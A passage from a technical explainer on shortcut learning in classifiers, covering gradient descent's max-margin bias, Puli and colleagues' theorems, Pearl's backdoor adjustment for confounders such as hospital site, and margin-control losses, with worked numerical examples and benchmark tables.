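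### Why gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution

The log-loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights by the same factor increases every margin and lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, but the label the classifier chooses depends only on their direction, meaning their sizes relative to each other. In the task above, infinitely many directions classify all the training examples correctly.

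Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which of them gradient descent approaches. It is the direction of the weights w that solve

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the max-margin solution: among all weights of a given overall size, it makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Nothing in the log-loss asks for it explicitly.

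This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m) when its margin m is large. An example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with a margin of 10. If all the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of the weights.

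The result describes a limit that training approaches very slowly. After t steps, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t, so a classifier with a tiny loss may still be some distance from that direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the result holds for a large family of losses that fall off faster than any polynomial, but fails for losses with heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues warned that Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, changes which solution training favours, but Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam has a similar preference for large margins.

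Theorists usually consider this preference an advantage. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain why trained classifiers do well on new data, since standard bounds guarantee good performance for predictors with large margins. These bounds assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Puli and colleagues proved that in their task the max-margin solution can depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number in the leftover group, d the number of inputs, and B the factor that scales the shortcut (10 in the experiment). The theorem says that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

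- n > N₀,
- 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), and
- B > C₂ √(d/k),

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin weights satisfy B·w_shortcut > w_stable. The left side is what the shortcut adds to or subtracts from the score, and the right side is the same for the stable feature. In the leftover group, the two have opposite signs, so the score of a new leftover example is on average on the wrong side of zero. Accuracy in that group is then no better than chance.

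The proof compares the ‖w‖² needed to give every training example a margin of at least 1 in different ways. The table gives approximate values for large d.

| Strategy | Cost ‖w‖² | Margin in the shortcut group | Margin in the leftover group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut only | 1/B² | 1 | −1 |
| Shortcut, plus noise for the exceptions | 1/B² + 4k/d | about 1 | about 1 |

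The shortcut needs only a small weight because its values are large, but it misclassifies the leftover group. The classifier can correct this by multiplying each leftover example's noise by its label, adding up the results and using a small multiple γ of the sum as its weights on the noise. A leftover example's own noise is part of that sum, so its margin rises by about γd. Setting γ to 2/d raises it by 2, from −1 to 1. For an example in the shortcut group, the sum consists of unrelated noise, so its margin changes only by a random amount of around γ√(kd), or 2√(k/d), which is small if there are many more inputs than leftover examples. With 3,000 inputs and 10 leftover examples, the squared weights add up to about 0.02, or somewhat more after allowing for these random changes, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone.

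A classifier that relies mainly on the stable feature could also exploit the noise, so the proof has to show that doing so can't achieve a smaller weight norm than relying on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues show that when d is much larger than k, any classifier that depends at least as much on the stable feature as on the shortcut has a squared weight norm of at least about 10k/d. The recipe in the table has a squared norm of about 4k/d plus 1/B², which is smaller if B is large enough.

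The theorem does not cover the experiment that motivated it. The constants in the proof make C₁ more than five million, so even with 1,000 examples and a single exception, the theorem would require over 40 million inputs. The experiment had 300 inputs and about 100 exceptions. There, the recipe in the table would give a value of about 1.3 for the quantity that the max-margin solution minimises. The stable feature alone gives a lower value, so the max-margin solution must be some other mixture. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, and the experiment suggests that these are. The theorem still identifies a mechanism, but for datasets of ordinary size the evidence comes from the simulations.

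A corollary extends the result to classifiers with fewer parameters than training examples, but the same reservation applies. With the constants in the proof, the corollary requires over 100 million examples, and exceptions must be extremely rare.

### Rival explanations

**Simplicity bias** is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Puli and colleagues object that this describes only early training and does not explain why the network fails to learn the stable feature later. Simplicity bias also cannot explain their result, because the shortcut and the stable feature in their task are both linear.

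A newer proof answers part of the first objection. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are equal, so neither is informative without the other. The third input is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. Early in training, the network's signals for the true rule and the shortcut grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by a comfortable margin, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the growth of the true rule slows exponentially. With an amount of data that would be enough to learn the rule without the shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches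 the label and zero on the rest as the number of inputs grows.

This proof requires λ, the fraction of examples that are exceptions, to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network eventually learned the rule when exceptions were common enough. The shortcut's weight first rose and then fell, because the remaining errors were concentrated among the exceptions and pushed it down. Some hidden units came to represent the rule, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified version with a single unit, the rule's growth rate is 2λ(1−λ) ln((1−λ)/λ), which is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. A stronger association can therefore slow learning so much that training stops long before the network learns the rule.

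The network in this analysis receives new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions. A classifier can therefore come to rely on a shortcut without memorising noise, just as it can when the features are equally complex.

**Gradient starvation**, proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues in 2021, is the idea that once a network learns one feature, the loss on most examples is so small that little gradient remains for learning the others. Puli and colleagues point out that the original analysis assumes the inputs of any two examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding up the products gives almost zero. In the linear task, the shortcut and the stable feature alone contribute 101 to this sum whenever two examples share the same label and shortcut. This shows only that the original proof does not apply to the task. The penalty that Pezeshki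 and colleagues derived from their theory still works there, but the theory does not explain why. The slowdown that LaBonte and Muthukumar prove in a different setting is much like starvation.

**Overparameterisation** means having more parameters than training examples, which lets a classifier memorise exceptions. It can make shortcuts worse, but shortcuts can arise without it, as they did in the linear classifier with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. However, the max-margin explanation does require some room to memorise. Puli and colleagues note that Ahuja and colleagues, whose earlier analysis included no noise inputs, concluded that ordinary training learns only the stable feature. Theorem 1 requires the number of inputs to be large relative to the number of exceptions, not the whole training set. A strong association leaves few exceptions, which makes them easier to memorise.

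The most direct challenge to the max-margin explanation comes from Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They study linear networks trained on examples that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that follow the shortcut. They use squared error, which penalises a score for being too high as well as too low and so does not push margins upwards without limit. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster j has size

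π_j‖μ_j‖ / (σ² + π_j‖μ_j‖²)

where π_j is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ_j‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that every centre is at distance 1 and the variance is 0.5. A cluster with 45% of the examples then gets a weight of 0.47, and a cluster with 5% gets 0.09. If the variance is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The larger cluster dominates only if examples within clusters vary enough.

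Lim and colleagues also prove that log-loss with a strong penalty on large scores leads to the same direction as squared error. Controlling the margin can therefore leave the shortcut in place, and they conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

This is consistent with Puli and colleagues, who show that in their task a classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use the stable feature alone. Equal margins are possible there because the stable feature is always +1 or −1. In the clusters, the features vary from example to example, so no linear classifier can equalise all the margins, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Medical images are probably more like the clusters, since the same disease looks different from patient to patient.

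### Whether a clinical label leaves room for the confounder

Some clinical labels are almost as easy to read from the input as hair colour is from a photograph. Tan and colleagues use one dataset in which the label is whether a note mentions drug abuse, which a careful reader can usually tell. In another, the label is whether the patient died, which a reader often cannot tell from the note. A voice recording also does not determine whether someone has Parkinson disease, and an X-ray may leave pneumonia uncertain.

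Puli and colleagues point out that even when the label is uncertain, the best predictor ignores the confounder if the stable feature captures everything in the input that helps to predict the label. They mention online comments whose toxicity is ambiguous. If readers everywhere disagree about the same comments at the same rate, knowing who wrote a comment does not help to predict its label.

Diagnoses often fail this condition. When the disease causes the appearance on the scan, the same ambiguous appearance is more likely to indicate disease at a hospital where the disease is more common, as with the shadow that indicated an 84% probability of disease at one hospital and 11% at the other. When the label records a radiologist's reading of the image, the condition could hold, but only if radiologists at every site apply the same standard. Mount Sinai's more liberal labelling of pneumonia would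 violate the condition.

Many clinical tasks probably involve both mechanisms, because the confounder is redundant for patients with unmistakable signs and informative for patients whose signs are ambiguous. A classifier that gets the exceptions in its training data right but does much worse on new exceptions from the same hospitals has memorised the old ones. This is weak evidence that the confounder is redundant, since a network can also memorise exceptions when the confounder is informative.

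The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If the stable feature determines the label, a loss function that discourages large margins may be enough, because the best predictor on the training distribution is already the one we want. If the confounder adds information about the label, the best predictor uses the confounder, so approximating that predictor more closely will not help. Backdoor adjustment instead changes which predictor the classifier is trained to approximate.

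## Backdoor adjustment: derivation, algorithm and worked example

Backdoor adjustment is a formula for estimating the effect of an exposure on an outcome from non-experimental data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it for causal inference. Landeiro and Culotta adapted it in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016) to train classifiers that depend less on a confounder.

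### Pearl's formula

Consider again the effect of chronic kidney disease (x) on death (y), with age (z) as the confounder. By the law of total probability, the death rate among people with the disease is

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) · P(z|x)

Here P(z|x) is the age distribution of people with kidney disease, who are older than average.

Now imagine an intervention that gives people the disease regardless of their age, which Pearl writes as do(x). The people with the disease would then have the same ages as everyone else, so P(z) replaces P(z|x). Within each age group, the death rate of people with the disease would stay the same, as long as no other factor raises the risk of both the disease and death. The result is the backdoor formula:

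P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z) · P(z)

*Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* applies the backdoor adjustment formula to risk factors for disease and notes that it differs from ordinary probability only in replacing P(z|x) with P(z).

The name comes from causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A backdoor path, such as kidney disease ← age → death, connects x to y and starts with an arrow pointing into x. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, for the formula to yield a causal effect, the variables in z must block every backdoor path and none may be a consequence of x.

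In Landeiro and Culotta's diagram for text classification, the confounder influences both the words and the label. The diagram meets these conditions, but they make no causal claim, since it would be strange to say that using a word causes someone to have a label. In medical imaging, by contrast, the label usually affects the input, because the disease changes the scan. The case for using the formula in prediction therefore depends on how it changes a classifier's scores.

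In ordinary prediction, an input x affects the score both through P(y|x,z), as evidence about the label at each site, and through P(z|x), as evidence about which site the patient attended. The formula removes the second influence by using P(z), which is the same for every input, in place of P(z|x). *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), which applies the formula to scores for language models' reasoning, describes the result as a score computed as if the confounder could take either value, whatever the input shows.

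A hospital's acronym T gives no further information about the label y once the hospital z is known, so its adjusted score is Σ P(y|z) · P(z). This sum is the overall rate of the label, so the acronym no longer affects the prediction.

### A worked example with two sites

Ding and colleagues sampled their training notes so that drug abuse appeared in half of the notes from the University of Washington (site A) and a fifth of those from MIMIC-III (site B). Suppose that the two sites supply equally many notes, and that a certain note reveals nothing except that it comes from site A with 90% probability. Ordinary prediction gives it a score of

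0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47

A note that points to site B with the same certainty gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. Backdoor adjustment gives both notes the same score:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

Next, suppose some notes also contain a term that multiplies the odds of drug abuse by 4 at either site. At site A, the odds rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 0.8. At site B, they rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 0.5. The adjusted score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, whichever site the rest of the note suggests, so the adjustment removes the site's influence but keeps the term's.

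The table's last column gives the correct probabilities if the two sites later swap label rates, so that drug abuse appears in a fifth of the notes from site A and half of those from site B.

| The note contains | Ordinary score | Adjusted score | Correct probability after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clue to site A | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| A clue to site B | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| A clue to site A and the term | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
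| A clue to site B and the term | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Before the exchange, the ordinary scores are exactly right and the adjusted scores are off by 11 to 13 percentage points. Afterwards, the ordinary scores are off by 24 points and the adjusted scores are still off by 11 to 13. Adjustment therefore loses some accuracy if nothing shifts but limits the error if something does.

The adjusted scores are not the correct probabilities for any particular new population. If the rate became 35% at both sites, a score of 0.35 would be correct for notes without the term, but the correct probability for notes with it would be 0.68. The formula averages each site's probability of the label given the term, calculated at the old label rates, and those probabilities change when the rates do.

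In the example, the confounder adds information about the label. If a stable feature determines the label completely, P(y|x,z) is the same for every z, and the adjustment formula gives the same answer as ordinary prediction. Any benefit must then come from how the classifier is fitted.

### The algorithm

Landeiro and Culotta's method requires the confounder's value for every training example but not for the cases it later classifies. The procedure below is for a confounder with two values.

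1. Append two features to each training example. They are (v, 0) if z = 0 and (0, v) if z = 1, where v is a number chosen in advance, 1 by default.
2. Fit a logistic classifier to the enlarged examples, with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients (L2 regularisation). This is the model of P(y|x,z).
3. Estimate P(z) as the share of training examples with each value.
4. To classify a new case, compute its probability twice, once with (v, 0) appended and once with (0, v).
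5. Average the two probabilities, weighted by P(z).

The procedure requires only one training run and adds negligible work at prediction. It does not use a new patient's site, even if the hospital knows it.

Averaging the two probabilities in the last step does not change how the classifier ranks the notes. In this model, the site adds a constant to the log-odds, so both probabilities rise and fall together as the words change. The averaging only moves the point at which the score crosses 0.5. Any difference in AUC or AUPRC from an ordinary logistic classifier must therefore come from the word coefficients, which change because the confounder was included during fitting.

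By the omitted-variable formula, adding gender to the regression in the smoking example would lower the gendered word's coefficient from 0.2 to zero. In a penalised classifier with thousands of words, adding gender does not bring such coefficients all the way to zero, and v is meant to bring them closer.

### The strength parameter v

Landeiro and Culotta explain why two extra features can matter among thousands of words by pointing to undertraining, a known weakness of regularised classifiers. When a few features predict the label very well, the classifier gives weaker features smaller coefficients than they should have. They cite an early self-driving system that was trained on a road with a prominent ditch beside it. The system learned to rely mainly on the ditch and drove poorly where there was no ditch.

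The appended features are meant to cause undertraining. They supply the confounder directly, so the words that only indicate it are no longer needed and their coefficients shrink. At prediction, averaging over z also removes the influence of the appended features.

The penalty works against this. The classifier maximises

log-likelihood − λₓ Σ(θₓ)² − λ_z Σ(θ_z)²

where θₓ are the coefficients of the words, θ_z are those of the confounder features, and the two λs set the strength of each penalty. A squared penalty favours many small coefficients over one large one. With equal penalties, the classifier can represent gender more cheaply by spreading it over many gendered words than by relying on the confounder features.

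Lowering λ_z solves this problem, and so does raising v. If a feature has the value 10 instead of 1, a coefficient a tenth as large shifts the log-odds by the same amount, and the penalty on that coefficient is a hundredth as large. In general, using v is equivalent to dividing λ_z by v². Raising v works only if the features are not standardised, because rescaling them all to the same spread would cancel v.

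An extreme case shows how much v can matter. Suppose that 100 words each reveal gender perfectly, and that a single confounder feature is v for women and 0 for men. Representing a given effect of gender with the smallest L2 penalty gives the confounder feature a share of v²/(v² + 100). With v = 1, the words keep 99% of the effect, so averaging over z removes almost none of it. With v = 10 they keep half, and with v = 100 they keep 1%. Real words are less reliable clues to gender, so the confounder feature takes a larger share than this calculation suggests, and even v = 1 removes some of the effect.

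Landeiro and Culotta varied v when classifying users as being from New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. When the shift was large, accuracy was low and flat for v below 0.1, then rose by 15 percentage points as v increased and levelled off from about v = 10.

A larger v is not always better, because a strongly adjusted classifier gives up some average performance. To choose a value without seeing any data from deployment, Landeiro and Culotta rehearse the shift on the training data. They repeatedly draw pairs of smaller datasets from it, one for fitting and one for validation, and vary the relation between confounder and label in each. They then fit a classifier with each candidate v (by default 1, 10, 100 and 1,000) on every pair, measure F1 on the validation part, and choose the v that maximises

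mean(F1) − (1/λ) · standard deviation(F1)

Here λ sets the trade-off between performance and consistency, and is unrelated to the two penalties. Suppose v = 5 gives a mean F1 of 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while v = 10 gives 0.83 with 0.03. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.79 and 0.80, so the rule selects v = 10. With λ = 4, they are about 0.828 and 0.823, so it selects v = 5.

In the two-city task, the rule selected v = 10 at the default λ = 1, v = 5 when λ was large and v = 50 when λ was close to zero. A small λ suits someone who expects a shift soon. The rehearsal needs enough examples of every combination of label and confounder to build the more extreme datasets, and strongly confounded data may contain too few of these examples.

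The choice of v mattered less with clinical notes. Ding and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 and found similar results on average, but the results varied more between repeated runs with 1 and 100, so they used 10.

### What happens to the coefficients

To check that the adjustment works as intended, Landeiro and Culotta trained three classifiers on Twitter data in which 90% of the men lived in New York and 90% of the women in Los Angeles. One was an ordinary logistic classifier, and the other two used backdoor adjustment with v = 1 and v = 10. They then compared the coefficients of the ten words most associated with city and the ten most associated with gender.

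The city words included "brooklyn", "dodgers", "freeway" and "disneyland". Adjustment reduced their coefficients a little, but the words remained important. The gender words included "bestie", "makeup", "leggings" and "xoxo". Their coefficients moved very close to zero, and closer with v = 10 than with v = 1. These coefficients were fairly small even in the ordinary classifier, but a user's tweets contain many such words, and their contributions add up.

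Twenty words are a small selection, so Landeiro and Culotta also checked all roughly 22,000 features for signs of Simpson's paradox, in which an association has one direction in a whole population and the opposite direction in every subgroup.

Suppose that New Yorkers tweet the word "brunch" more than people in Los Angeles do, and women more than men. Among men, 10% of New Yorkers and 5% of Angelenos use it. Among women, 50% of New Yorkers and 40% of Angelenos do. If 90% of the New Yorkers in a sample are men and 90% of the Angelenos are women, 14% of the sampled New Yorkers use the word, compared with 36.5% of the Angelenos. A classifier trained without accounting for gender would treat "brunch" as a sign of Los Angeles, even though both men and women use it more in New York.

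For each method, they counted the features whose coefficient had one sign when the classifier was fitted to everyone and the opposite sign when it was fitted to men and women separately. As the association between gender and city in the training data became extreme, the percentage of such features grew quickly for the ordinary classifier and for adjustment with v = 1, but stayed roughly constant for adjustment with v = 10. They saw a similar pattern in film reviews, where the label was whether the review was positive and the confounder was whether the film was horror.

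The percentage also grew when they removed the association by discarding examples until all four combinations of gender and city were equally common. Unlike backdoor adjustment, which keeps all the data, this method leaves few examples when the association is extreme. With so few examples, chance determines the sign of many coefficients, which probably explains the growth.

Shrinking the coefficient for "bestie" removes a shortcut, and correcting the sign of the coefficient for "brunch" recovers valid evidence about the city that the confounder had hidden. Both analyses describe word-based classifiers, whose coefficients are easy to interpret.

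### The assumptions

Backdoor adjustment requires a record of the confounder for each training example. Hospitals usually know where a note came from, but many datasets lack details such as smoking history. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) extends the method to confounders that a separate classifier has to predict, but errors in those predictions weaken the adjustment.

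Every combination of label and confounder must also occur in the training data. The early COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues replicated don't meet this condition, since all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. P(y|x,z) is then 1 for the first source and 0 for the second, whatever the image shows. The formula therefore gives every image the same score, the first source's share of the data (about 0.4%). This removes the shortcut, but the scores can't distinguish positive patients from negative ones.

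The violation in the Bridge2AI voice data is partial, because only the Canadian participants lack healthy controls. If the penalty on the confounder features is weak, a logistic classifier can predict the Canadians' diagnoses from country alone and learn the voice coefficients almost entirely from the Americans. This is close to dropping the Canadians, as Shukla and colleagues did, but it also inflates the scores. About a quarter of the participants were Canadian, so even the healthiest voice would score about 0.25 or more.

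Finally, the model of P(y|x,z) has to be right. The standard version gives each word one coefficient for all sites, so a word must change the odds by the same factor everywhere. Clinical abbreviations can break this rule. "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis in a neurology clinic and mitral stenosis in a cardiology clinic. If the label is multiple sclerosis, "MS" should have a large coefficient in neurology and a small one in cardiology, so a shared coefficient is wrong for both.

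Landeiro and Culotta point out that backdoor adjustment works with any classifier that estimates P(y|x,z), so one could add a separate coefficient for each word at each site. But each coefficient would then be estimated from fewer examples, and the estimates for rare combinations of word and site would worsen most.

### Several confounders, and confounders with many values

The formula stays the same with more than one confounder. Each contributes its own appended features, and the sum runs over every combination of their values. Two binary confounders have four combinations and ten have 1,024, so estimating how common each combination is becomes harder. Landeiro and Culotta offer three ways to do it:

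- Count how often each combination occurs in the training data. This makes no assumptions about how the confounders are related, but it needs many examples.
- Treat the confounders as independent and multiply their separate frequencies. This works with any number of confounders, but it is wrong if, for example, one hospital has older patients than another.
- Multiply factors for each pair of confounders, which captures relations between two at a time but none that involve three or more.

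They used the first method in experiments on Yelp reviews, predicting whether a review was positive. The confounders were whether the business served food and either its location or the reviewer's gender. Counting was sufficient because there were several thousand reviews and only four combinations of confounder values.

Choosing P(z) also means judging which population matters. Landeiro and Culotta use the training frequencies, as do Tan and colleagues, while *Causal Reward Adjustment* describes equal weights as common practice. If site A supplied 80% of the notes in the two-site example, a note with no evidence beyond its site would score 0.44 with the training frequencies and 0.35 with equal weights. In a logistic model with one coefficient per word, this choice doesn't affect the ranking, for the same reason that the averaging doesn't, but it does affect the cut-off.

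Confounders such as age, pollution exposure and smoking intensity are continuous. Tan and colleagues regard removing them as an open problem, because some existing methods have no natural extension to continuous confounders. Backdoor adjustment can be extended to them in principle. A classifier could take age as a number, compute a new patient's probability at the age of each training patient, and average the results. It would then have to model correctly how risk changes with age, and a single coefficient for age would make the log-odds linear in age. Sorting patients into age bands avoids this linearity but does not correct for age differences within each band.

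*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) describes another variant, which needs no recorded confounders. A neural network learns M typical artefacts from the skin images themselves. It separates the features of the lesion from those of the surroundings, combines the lesion features with each artefact in turn, and averages the M resulting predictions with equal weights. The adjustment therefore sums over learned artefacts instead of known confounder values. If one of the learned artefacts is actually a sign of disease, the averaging will remove useful evidence, and there is no record of the confounder to check it against.

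### Text embeddings and fine-tuned networks

Language models represent a text as a list of numbers called an embedding. To adjust for a confounder, one can append the confounder features to the embedding instead of to a list of words, without changing the rest of the algorithm. Ding and colleagues did this with Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns each clinical note into 384 numbers. Adjustment made performance more stable under shift, but it helped less than it did for a classifier based on words.

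Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, measured how steeply AUPRC changed as the ratio of the two sites' label rates moved away from its training value. A slope of zero means the shift has no effect on AUPRC. In one setting with Sentence-BERT, adjustment reduced the size of the slope from 0.035 to 0.005. The improvement was relatively small with Llama 2, a larger language model.

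Words and embeddings may behave differently because each word has its own coefficient, while each number in an embedding mixes many aspects of the text. Undertraining can remove the effect of the word "bestie" without changing that of "brooklyn". With embeddings, the classifier has to find a combination of the 384 numbers that tracks drug abuse and is unrelated to the site, and such a combination may not exist. Ding and colleagues hypothesize that contextual embeddings are too sensitive for a logistic classifier to model well.

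The language model stayed fixed in these experiments. Fine-tuning, which continues training all of the model's weights on the new task, is more common. Tan and colleagues say that backdoor adjustment is not intended for fine-tuning, and they left it out of their main comparison of methods. They did report the worst-group accuracy of backdoor adjustment with BERT, an older language model, after reversing the association between confounder and label.

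| Task | Confounder | Ordinary training | Backdoor adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Hospital source | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Hate speech | Source of the text | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Toxic online comments | Mention of Black people | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Fiction or other genre | 0.36 | 0.33 |

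Backdoor adjustment did much worse than ordinary training on the drug abuse notes, where it had helped simpler classifiers, but better at predicting death in hospital. The comparison somewhat favours ordinary training, because Tan and colleagues tuned its settings for each dataset but used default settings for backdoor adjustment.

The undertraining argument gives little reason to expect success here. It depends on the penalty being smaller when the model represents the confounder through the appended features than through the words. A fine-tuned network can change its whole representation of the text, so it may still extract the site from the words even when the site is supplied. It can also memorise the training examples that do not fit the association, in which case the formula averages wrong probabilities.

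## Penalties on the margin: how they work and what they achieved

Log-loss always falls as a margin grows, so ordinary training allows big differences between margins. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that rise again once a margin passes a chosen point. This method, which they call margin control (MARG-CTRL), is meant to give all training examples the same margin.

### Why equal margins remove a shortcut

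In their linear task, the stable feature always equals the label y, and the shortcut is B times a variable z that usually equals the label. Without the noise inputs, the score is w_y·y + w_z·B·z. Multiplying it by the label gives the margin:

- w_y + B·w_z where the shortcut and the label agree
- w_y − B·w_z where they disagree

The two are equal only if w_z = 0, which means that the classifier ignores the shortcut.

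Suppose B = 10, w_y = 1 and w_z = 0.05, so the margins are 1.5 and 0.5. Log-loss does not force w_z down to zero, because multiplying both weights by 100 raises the margins to 150 and 50, where the loss is practically zero for every example. If the loss is instead lowest at a margin of 1, then 1.5 is too large and 0.5 is too small. Lowering w_z corrects both margins, whereas changing w_y improves one and worsens the other. Training can therefore remove the shortcut without any record of which examples follow it.

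In their Theorem 2, Puli and colleagues extend this argument to the full task, with its noise inputs. Suppose there are more training examples than inputs per example. If a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 its weight on the stable feature is b and all its other weights are zero.

If the noise weights were not all zero, the weighted noise in each example would have to equal the difference between b and the margin from the other two features, a difference that takes only two values. The classifier has d − 2 noise weights, so it can satisfy this condition in d − 2 examples. At least three examples remain, and their noise is independent of the rest, so the probability that the same weights also fit them exactly is zero. The noise weights must therefore all be zero, and the two-feature argument then gives w_z = 0.

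The last step requires at least one training example of each kind. If the shortcut always matches the label, as the image source did in the early COVID-19 datasets, every margin equals w_y + B·w_z, and the classifier can split this sum between the two features in any way.

Unlike the theorem about max-margin solutions, Theorem 2 has no enormous constants. Its condition holds in the original experiment, which has 300 inputs and 1,000 examples. However, the theorem assumes that the margins are exactly equal, and training only approaches this.

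The condition d < n matters because, with more inputs than examples, noise can make up any difference between the margins. Infinitely many classifiers then have equal margins, and some of them use the shortcut. Preferring small weights does not necessarily avoid those. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are exceptions, there are 10,000 inputs, and B = 10. By a rough calculation, among the classifiers that give every example a margin of 1, the one with the smallest weights gets about 0.70 of an ordinary example's margin from the shortcut, 0.04 from the stable feature and the rest from noise.

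Neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that more than one solution can then have equal margins, and they rely on experiments to show that margin control still helps.

### Four losses with a preferred margin

In the table, m is the margin, ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) is the ordinary log-loss, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The user chooses T, u and λ. The numbers are for T = 1, u = 1 and λ = 0.1.

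| Loss | Formula | Margin with the lowest loss | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 | Loss at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-loss | ℓ(m) | none | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Damped | ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.28 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Stitched | ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, ℓ(2u − m) if m > u | 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 8.00 |
| Logarithmic penalty | ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) | 2.65 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Squared penalty (spectral decoupling) | ℓ(m) + λ·m² | 1.18 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 10.00 |

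As the margin grows, all four losses fall to a minimum and then rise, but they penalise confident correct predictions differently. The damped loss multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. This damped margin peaks at 0.278T, when the original margin is 1.278T, and then falls towards zero. A very confident correct prediction therefore has a loss of about 0.69, the same as a score of zero, which favours neither label. The loss curve is almost flat at such large margins, so training reduces them only weakly.

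The stitched loss is symmetric around a margin of u. With u = 1, a correct prediction with a margin of 3 has the same loss as a wrong one with a margin of −1. However large the margin becomes, the loss still pushes it strongly back towards u.

The logarithmic penalty is the mildest at moderate margins and grows slowly. The squared penalty grows fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues derived it from their theory of gradient starvation and called it spectral decoupling. Both depend only on the size of the score, so they also increase the loss for a confident wrong prediction.

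None of these losses uses the confounder, so a hospital that doesn't know which variable is confounding its data could still train with these losses. Each pass through the data takes as long as in ordinary training.

On the linear task, classifiers trained with the four losses were 100% accurate, or close to it, after the association was reversed. They needed at most 5,000 passes, whereas ordinary training still gave an accuracy below 50% after 50,000. A network with 200 hidden units also reached 100%.

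Giving all margins the same ceiling can also cause problems in real datasets where one label is much more common than the other. Training may reduce the loss on the common class first and overfit the rare one, and the classifier may end up predicting the common class for everyone. Puli and colleagues therefore use versions with separate settings for each class. In the two penalties, for example, they replace m² with (f − γ)², where f is the score and γ is a target score that depends on the class. This is meant to make margins uniform within each class, but not necessarily between classes.

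### Tests on photographs and online comments

In 2023, Puli and colleagues tested the losses on three standard non-clinical datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, and the shortcut is the water or land background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcuts are mentions of demographic groups. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network for the photographs and the language model BERT for the comments.

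They compared margin control with ordinary training and two methods that train twice. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary classifier, then a new one that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses an ordinary classifier to guess which examples follow the shortcut, then trains a second classifier to represent examples with the same label similarly, whether or not they follow the shortcut.

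None of the methods used records of the confounder in training. Puli and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate, and when to stop training, in two ways. The first used worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires records of the confounder for that data. The second needed only the labels and used average accuracy over the two classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data in percent, first for tuning with confounder records and then without.

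| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
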